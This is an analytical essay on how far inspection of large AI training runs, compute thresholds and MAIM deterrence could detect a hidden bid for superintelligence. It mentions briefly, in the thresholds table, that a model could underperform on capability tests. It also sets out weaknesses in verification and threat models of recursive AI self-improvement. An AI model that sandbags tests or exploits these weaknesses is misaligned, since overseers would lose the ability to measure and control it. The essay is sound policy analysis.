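# Algorithmic Research and Small Experiments: What the Inspection of AI Training Runs Can Miss

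## What inspecting a training run can show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers and officials want governments to limit, delay or deter these efforts. The most capable AI models have so far come from very large training runs, each of which uses thousands of specialized chips for months in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Most of the proposals rely on this, because inspectors can find the buildings and count the chips.

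Critics object that an attempt to build superintelligence might consist mainly of research into better methods, done through many small experiments, none large enough to trigger an inspection. Judging this objection requires knowing how developers make a model and what an inspector could learn about a training run.

### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called parameters. To train it, a program repeatedly feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. One continuous training process is called a training run. Engineers measure its size by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

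Analysts measure computing power in "H100 equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Real workloads reach only part of that peak. In training, about half is common, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND of how states could check on each other's AI work. At that rate, 2,500 H100s would take about three months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 25,000 would take the same time to complete a run of 10^26.

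The developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models, varying the design of the network, the mixture of data or the rule for updating the parameters. They compare the results and extrapolate to the size they intend to build. The developer then pretrains one large model, which means training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code. In post-training, the developer makes this model more useful by training it further on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The developer then tests the model and releases it, either to the public or only to the company's own staff.

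In practice the stages overlap. Experiments continue throughout, some large runs fail, and developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Research computing includes all of this, and the final training run, which produces the released model, may be a small part of the total. Much of the rest goes into algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability with less computing or more capability with the same computing. As methods improve, any fixed amount of computing corresponds to more capability. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given capability, a run of 10^25 FLOP will achieve what previously took 2 × 10^25, and counting chips will not reveal the change.

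### What the law counts

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, or an authority may inspect or stop it. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, wrote that thresholds are appealing because, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability and regulators can define and measure it fairly easily. They doubted that thresholds would be a complete solution, because new approaches might need less compute and developers would have a reason to count it in ways that keep them under the limit. They compared this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 has led people to split large sums into smaller ones.

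The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. These duties began in August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

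The European threshold is a presumption, so the Commission can also decide to place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. Even so, the drafters did not have early experimental models in mind.

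Three American states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only California's law is in force in December 2026. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law covers a developer from the start of training, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a stricter tier for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally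 within 15 days.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Most of the Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts separately, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

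None of these laws caps the size of a training run or sends inspectors into data centers to look for undisclosed runs. Each imposes duties once a model's training has used a set amount of computing, though some scholars would rather base the duties on the developer's research spending. California's list of the computing to count does not include experiments on small models that the developer discards.

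### How states would inspect each other's runs

A company that misstates its computing to a regulator at home risks fines and lawsuits. A rival government can't impose those penalties, so it would want to check for itself. This need would arise under an international treaty that capped or paused training, and also under deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centers. A state that makes such a threat needs to know what its rival is training, and a state that wants to avoid sabotage needs a way to prove that it is not making a bid.

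Inspecting training runs would begin with the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because chips are physical, countable and hard to copy, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, every owner of a large cluster would declare it. Inspectors would trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that nobody had diverted enough of them to fill an undeclared data center. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favors halting the development of more powerful AI, adds simpler measures that could start almost immediately, such as visits to count chips and cameras left on site.

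Next, the owners and users of each large cluster would declare what the chips had been doing. A declaration would include the trained model, the data, the training code and intermediate results. Because these are a developer's most valuable secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that trusted computers examine them in a secured facility that releases little more than a verdict. To test whether a run happened as declared, the computers would pick segments of it at random, rerun them and check whether the results roughly match.

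The inspectors would then count. They know how many chips a site has and, from power meters, how many hours the chips were active. They also need to know how many of those hours the declared work explains. One of the methods in the RAND study uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that an efficient developer could reach. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one run of 10^25 FLOP. At 50% utilization, that run would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of other computation.

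If the agreed limit is 10^25 FLOP, the inspector can now say that no hidden run above the limit fitted into that month at that site. Nobody has to find out what the leftover chips were doing, because there were too few of them to break the limit. After four such months, however, the leftover adds up to more than 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector can no longer rule out a hidden run above the limit. A leftover doesn't prove bad faith, because an honest developer whose chips ran at 39% efficiency instead of the assumed 50% would leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency, and comparing the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

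A violator would target the step where a violation is most likely to be missed, so a series of checks is about as strong as its weakest step. The RAND study therefore proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every step on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they ran | Past features have often failed; insecure chips might need replacing |
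| Network taps | Vetted devices sample the traffic between chips for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs; trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
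| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence through spies, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can hardly check the findings |

The three human layers could start soonest because they need no new technology, and large teams make them stronger. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. The three technical layers were further off when the study appeared in July 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around them until engineers had built and attacked working versions. Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), even assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread a run across many small data centers. They judged that rules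 on data-center computing could not be verified at the time but could be after five years of serious effort. Experts disagree even more about the hardware. The UN board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### The part below the line

Even a perfect version of this system would leave smaller uses of computing unchecked, by design. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding on ordinary computing, perhaps down to consumer hardware, and would require more precision than sampling and power meters can give. They see this limit partly as a benefit, because it restricts what governments can pry into. They also concede that chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, so no regime can hold back a given capability forever. They briefly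 mention rules on compute-intensive algorithmic experiments as one burdensome way to gain time.

Small experiments that each fall below the floor can still be detected in bulk. A hundred experiments of 10^23 FLOP each total 10^25 FLOP, and the accounting at a declared site would pick up a total of that size. The developer would have to explain it, and could do so truthfully by declaring a hundred small runs. A rule that limits only the size of each run allows all of them, and gives the inspector no reason to ask whether one of them produced a method that cuts the compute needed for the next large run by a factor of ten.

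## The view that inspecting runs misses the research that matters

People who hold this view begin with a multiplication. What a developer gets out of a training run depends on how much computing goes into it and on how well the developer's methods use that computing. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the product effective compute:

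effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

An inspector who checks training runs sees only their physical compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of that compute at about fivefold a year for the largest models. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold. A perfectly enforced cap on run size would cut that growth to threefold a year, which is much slower but still fast.

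### How quickly a threshold goes stale

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and policy papers use it widely. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took F FLOP takes F ÷ g^t after t years. A tenfold fall therefore takes 1 ÷ log10(g) years, or about 2.1 years when g is 3. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American state laws, would need 10^25 about two years later and 10^24 about two years after that. If a treaty froze the largest run at 10^25 FLOP, a run of that size three years later could produce capabilities that used to take 2.7 × 10^26.

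Newer estimates are mostly higher, and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change this factor a lot. Using Meta's Llama 2 models gives a factor of about four, while using its Llama 3.1 models gives about twenty.

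Other researchers measure somewhat different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the data and the model size fixed, which excludes much of what developers improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models. Ho's own best guess in the newsletter also includes post-training. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the cheapest model so far to match each level of capability.

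| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

Even the lowest rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a decade. But all of these figures measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it needed 10^29 FLOP with present methods, the requirement would take more than eight years to fall to 10^25 at a threefold reduction a year, and four years at a tenfold reduction.

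### Why MIRI wants limits on chips and on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has based a draft treaty on this arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow no more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored facilities. It would also prohibit a narrow set of research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict both computing and research because AI improves through more computing and through better algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were limited. If only research were banned, for example, developers could keep scaling up their existing methods.

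One worry Scher and colleagues have about leaving research alone is that the clusters inspectors would have to find keep shrinking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that, with efficiency tripling each year, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 required only about 1,000 in 2024. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 25,000 H100s about three months. The trend can't be safely extended very far, but if it continued, 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, could do the equivalent in the same time after a little under seven years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take about four. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

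Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would at least give warning. Their example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. By the 2024 estimate, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. They also think it is possible that an approach to AI outside deep learning would need far less compute from the start. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend it here only because they see no other way to make a halt last.

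### What a rival might fail to see

Under a treaty, inspectors who discover that a threshold is out of date can ask to lower it, but a state that relies on deterrence may find out too late. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises this concern about MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to watch each other's computing, chips and data centers. Arnold accepts that these matter but considers them unreliable proxies for progress toward superintelligence. He proposes a "second big three" that may be equally important: new algorithms, new architectures (the designs of the networks) and ways of learning more from less data.

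He describes how a state could misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. Or American spy agencies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new architecture. The chips would look much as they had the month before, so the United States would not respond, and China would have superintelligence first. Under MAIM's own assumptions about the value of superintelligence, this mistake would be nearly irreversible.

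Arnold adds that breakthroughs can come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret them, and from many places, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that AI-assisted verification will help once AI development needs less computing, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist and might arrive too late. He proposes tracking more indicators, including talent and energy, and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since replied that a bid for superintelligence would still need enough computing for rivals to see it.

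When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington needed persuading. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A laboratory's research could begin to speed itself up without any single physical event marking the change.

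MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had reached a similar diagnosis, warning that a state could approach fully automated research in steps so small that none of them would clearly justify an attack. Its conclusion, however, was nearly the opposite of Arnold's. It would draw the forbidden line earlier rather than watch more kinds of progress, placing the line at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because a rival can observe those.

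### What DeepSeek disclosed

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Arnold stresses that it cost much less than its American rivals, that its developers credited better algorithms, and that it surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

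DeepSeek's own figures support him on the cost of the training runs. The company built R1 on top of an earlier model, V3. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) gave a total of 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is $5.576 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips for comparable or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). In September 2025 DeepSeek added that the further training that produced R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). At the same rental price, that would pay for about twelve days on those chips.

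Outside analysts find these numbers credible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculated about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining from the size of the model and its data, and found no evidence that the company had understated its costs. It estimated about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. The two add up to less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-eighth of the American one. The last stage, turning V3 into a reasoning model, is the most awkward for inspectors because it took 512 chips perhaps two weeks, well below the scale that Baker and colleagues propose to check.

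The example is much weaker evidence that research is cheap. DeepSeek's total for V3 explicitly excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a model to learn what it contributes. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that the company also used older A100 chips for preparatory work on a smaller prototype, and that outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The published figures therefore leave out how much computing it took to find the methods, which is what the objection depends on.

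DeepSeek did not hide its research either. Epoch AI observes that the company had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024. It had described an important one, a way for the model to use less memory when storing what it has already read, in a paper that June. The V3 report came out a month before R1. The officials who were surprised had overlooked published work, and governments can fix that without inspecting anyone.

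DeepSeek was also following others. Epoch AI judged it about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have indirectly gained some of those models' knowledge. The first developer to reach superintelligence would have no such predecessor to learn from. Although R1 is good evidence that a run below the legal thresholds can yield a model close to the frontier, it is poor evidence that such a run could produce the leading model.

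### Gains outside pretraining

R1's reinforcement learning also illustrates a legal problem that Caputo (2025) had raised in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Thresholds worked well when developers improved models mainly by pretraining them on more data with more chips. Regulators could roughly forecast a model's abilities from the size of the run, and only a few large companies could afford one. Caputo thought this period might be ending, as companies ran short of good training text and turned to reasoning, to data written by other models, and to using more compute when a model answers a question. If so, more companies could reach the limit of what pretraining offers and then compete on ideas, and regulators could no longer rely on run size to forecast abilities or watch only a few companies. Limits on chip exports would become less effective for the same reason.

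Later events partly support Caputo's view. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch's analysts also found that reasoning was as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. But they expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, and the largest runs are growing fivefold a year, which gives little reason to think that scaling has stopped working. The law has also changed. California includes post-training in its compute total, which covers some of what Caputo feared regulators would miss, but it doesn't include the compute a model uses when answering.

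Caputo himself expected that companies would look for new ways to turn computing power into progress, perhaps by automating research, and that scale might then matter again. He also rejects MIRI's proposed remedy, arguing that controlling ideas is very hard, would hold back useful work and would invite abuse. He cites DeepSeek's quick reproduction of o1's abilities as evidence of how little an outside group needs to know. He would rather have regulators count all the compute used to develop and run a model, require more openness from developers and hire more experts.

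### What the objection takes for granted

A hidden attempt to build superintelligence could rely on small experiments only if good ideas took little computing to find. DeepSeek's accounts don't settle whether they do. To test this, Peter Barnett of MIRI has cataloged the computing behind past innovations. Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, which would be hard to hide.

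The ideas would also have to work in large models, and developers can learn only a limited amount about that from small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total gain of about 7.9 times at the scale of a 10^15 FLOP run, far below the gains that other researchers infer for frontier models.

Finally, for the research to go unnoticed, nobody could be watching the researchers. Arnold himself thinks lax security at American laboratories gives Chinese intelligence an easier task than American intelligence has, and *Superintelligence Strategy* already lists the professional activities of AI scientists among the things a state should observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict, so they think inspectors could interview those people.

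## The view that superintelligence still requires large, visible computing

People who think superintelligence still requires large, visible computing accept that methods improve quickly and that effective compute is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency. They argue that a better method therefore helps most whoever runs it on the most chips. A secret project with a hundredth of the leading companies' computing would need methods a hundred times as efficient as theirs to match them. If the leaders' methods improve threefold a year, the project would have to be more than four years ahead of them in algorithmic research, and at tenfold a year it would have to be two years ahead. DeepSeek, the usual example of a company achieving more with less computing, was about six months behind the leaders.

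This argument is much stronger where nobody has capped computing. In an open race, the large developers would probably reach superintelligence before the small project did, so a state that relies on deterrence could reasonably concentrate on the largest clusters. Under a treaty that froze the large developers, the small project would not need to outpace them, and it could keep improving its methods until they were good enough to reach superintelligence with the chips it had.

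### Experiments that end in a large run

A secret program of small experiments should also become visible at the end. Its developers would have to train a large model with any method they found, if only because gains in small models do not always carry over to large ones, and rivals could see that training run.

The training run itself might give little warning. A cluster of 25,000 H100s now takes three months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If small experiments had produced a method that needs a tenth of the computing, the same cluster would match that run's result in nine days. Most of the warning would have to come from the cluster, which takes far longer to build.

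A cluster of that size should be hard to conceal, for some of the same reasons that make it easy to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rival states could sabotage frontier AI development as it is now. They write that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could harden its sites against attack, but only by spending time and money that it needs to compete.

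"Billions" describes the biggest developers better than it describes the American legal threshold. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, 25,000 H100s cost about $800 million. That is far more than most organizations could spend unnoticed, though many governments could easily afford it. How well intelligence agencies could find a site that a government was trying to hide is a separate question.

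Inspectors can also see a cluster without knowing its purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Two states could look at the same data centers and disagree about who was ahead.

### What *Superintelligence Strategy* would have states watch

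Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect intelligence agencies to routinely collect details of rival AI projects. They treat this espionage as the first step in an escalation that continues through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

Spies may not be able to tell a data center used in a bid for dominance from one that runs a popular chatbot, since both can use the same chips in the same kind of building. The threat of sabotage gives a rival a reason to declare its ordinary data centers, explain what they do and let inspectors check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

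Inspectors who read a developer's code could pass on its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system reads the code and commands on site and reports little more than whether the facility is following the rules. In August 2026, analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described a similar design in which the system wipes its memory after giving its answer. They judged that none of the technical means of verification were mature, and counted barely 50 people in the world working on them.

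Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect inspection of code and commands to help once AI development needs less computing, so they too must think the visibility of large clusters may not last. An inspector that reads code and commands can learn what the researchers are trying to do, which is much more than the size of a run.

### The reply to Arnold, and recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had earlier published Arnold's critique. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict and could drive states to attack early or by mistake. But they argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI program might even prefer outright war to waiting. They say MAIM at least offers graduated steps, continuing talks and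 some verification.

This is a fair defense of MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the observability problem that Arnold raised. The fact that every other policy would also miss a rival's new architecture doesn't make it easier to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the criticism that MAIM has no clear red line. They draw the line at intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. In a recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems would engineer the next generation of AI, which would then engineer the one after. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, too close for either to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with a working recursion could turn a lead of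 months into one that nobody could close.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AIs do AI research, fits the case for visible computing. A huge fleet of AI researchers needs more chips as it does more of the work, so a state that wanted to race this way would have a strong reason to use its largest clusters.

The reply is weaker on timing. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, had argued that recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If recursion proved too fast, they add, states could use the same transparency measures to agree on an earlier line with a wider margin.

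Some informed people now expect rapid progress. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. That year runs from the present to the end of the process, so his estimate does not show that recursion would take only weeks, but it does place a serious possibility at the short end of "months to years".

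Months would be enough time for a government to respond if it knew when they had started. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney calls recursion a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line and shares MIRI's worry that a state could approach it in small steps. A company takes such a step whenever it hands a few more research tasks to its AI systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid. Delaney notes that Russian pilots are cautious near NATO's borders, although no one has announced exactly what would get them shot down. In both examples, though, the victim would know that something had happened, and the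 uncertainty is about the response. With recursion, the victim might also be unsure whether the rival had done anything.

Delaney thinks a rival would probably notice a recursion, because he expects its early stages to be slow enough to detect. He considers a large, unexpected algorithmic breakthrough possible, but it would surprise him because progress so far has been fairly steady. He also points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, China could watch American data centers closely and still misjudge what they were producing.

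He estimates about a 25% chance that threats and attacks under MAIM would slow AI development substantially. That figure is the product of about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months or more, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

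### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), gives them a much smaller role than the deterrence argument needs. The paper is about domestic regulation of companies, and it proposes using a threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine which safety measures its developer must take.

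They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency handles pollution. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level, and fully assesses the risk only if it does. A crude first measure is acceptable if it is easy to apply and a better one follows.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude measure of risk. It correlates with a model's error during training, error correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They prefer it because better measures are difficult to use as a filter.

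| Measure | Relation to risk | Available before training? | Can a developer game it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Crude | Yes, as an estimate | Hardly, for a given method | Yes, without seeing the model's design |
| Effective compute | As good as the performance test behind it | No | Depends on the test | Only with more proprietary information |
| Capability tests | Closer, but imperfect | No | Yes, by having the model underperform | With difficulty |

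Effective compute, in the second row, bears on the objection about algorithms because it would reflect a tenfold improvement in method that a count of FLOP would miss. But regulators would have to agree on a performance test, run it on the finished model and learn the developer's methods to confirm the result. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now.

They also deny that algorithmic progress is a way of evading a threshold. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They expected better methods to lower the compute requirement gradually, so regulators could adjust the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold in response to algorithmic improvements.

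It is not obvious whether the threshold should be lowered or raised over time. Lowering it as methods improve keeps it at the same level of capability. But better methods and cheaper chips also let more small companies and universities train models above any given threshold, and lowering it would bring in still more of them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this may be a reason to raise it, though that would mean accepting more risk.

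### What has changed since 2024

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. Post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but it usually used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. They suggested a safety margin of perhaps a factor of ten for future improvements, and thought it unlikely that post-training would let a model skip several generations.

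Reasoning models weakened this part of their case within months. Epoch AI estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The European guidance and California's law both count post-training compute, and the European guidance also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data.

Later papers have mostly kept the compute threshold as a filter but point out gaps in it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through its hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) focuses on inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. It gives the example of a capability that would normally need 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model can reason longer or make many attempts at each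 question. No existing threshold regime places a duty on inference. *Beyond Training* still concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen at the training stage.

The threshold has therefore held up reasonably well as a first screen for finished models. Its margin for error is also larger than critics sometimes imply. A tenfold safety margin would absorb one algorithmic advance as large as the transformer.

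The filter is much less useful against a hidden bid for superintelligence. Companies below a legal threshold are mostly harmless. A regulator who misses a dangerous model can still act after its release, but under deterrence, a state that misses the decisive project may not get another chance to act. The filter also doesn't catch small experiments.

### Watching for recursion means watching research

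Intelligence recursion is a way of doing research, so a government that makes it the red line has to find out how its rival does research. Computing totals don't reveal this. Chips running AI researchers would spend much of their time generating text and code, as a chatbot's chips do. They would spend the rest running experiments, and an experiment takes the same number of FLOP whether a person or a machine designed it.

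The IFP analysts drew up a list of what outsiders would need to know in order to follow the automation of AI research inside a company. It includes:

- how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people;
- which tasks the company delegates to AI, and how often a person reviews or steps in;
- how the number of human research staff is changing;
- how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

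Companies disclose little of this, and only voluntarily. The safety frameworks required by California and New York cover internal models but don't have to include anything specific to automated research. IFP would leave most of these disclosures voluntary, and wants Congress to pass laws on risk management, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese laboratory executives, research leads and internal computer systems, alongside their tracking of chips.

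Even with access, an inspector would need a definition of meaningful human approval. International scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), it remains unclear what would make that approval meaningful. A manager might approve a thousand AI-designed experiments with one click, and somebody would have to look at how the laboratory works from day to day to decide whether that counts.

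Recent calls for restraint also cover research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP interprets this as setting thresholds for particular kinds of automated research, and having a company move people and computing to other work when it crosses one. Christiano goes further and thinks the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. A cap on the size of training runs would not pace automated research in this way or pause algorithmic progress.

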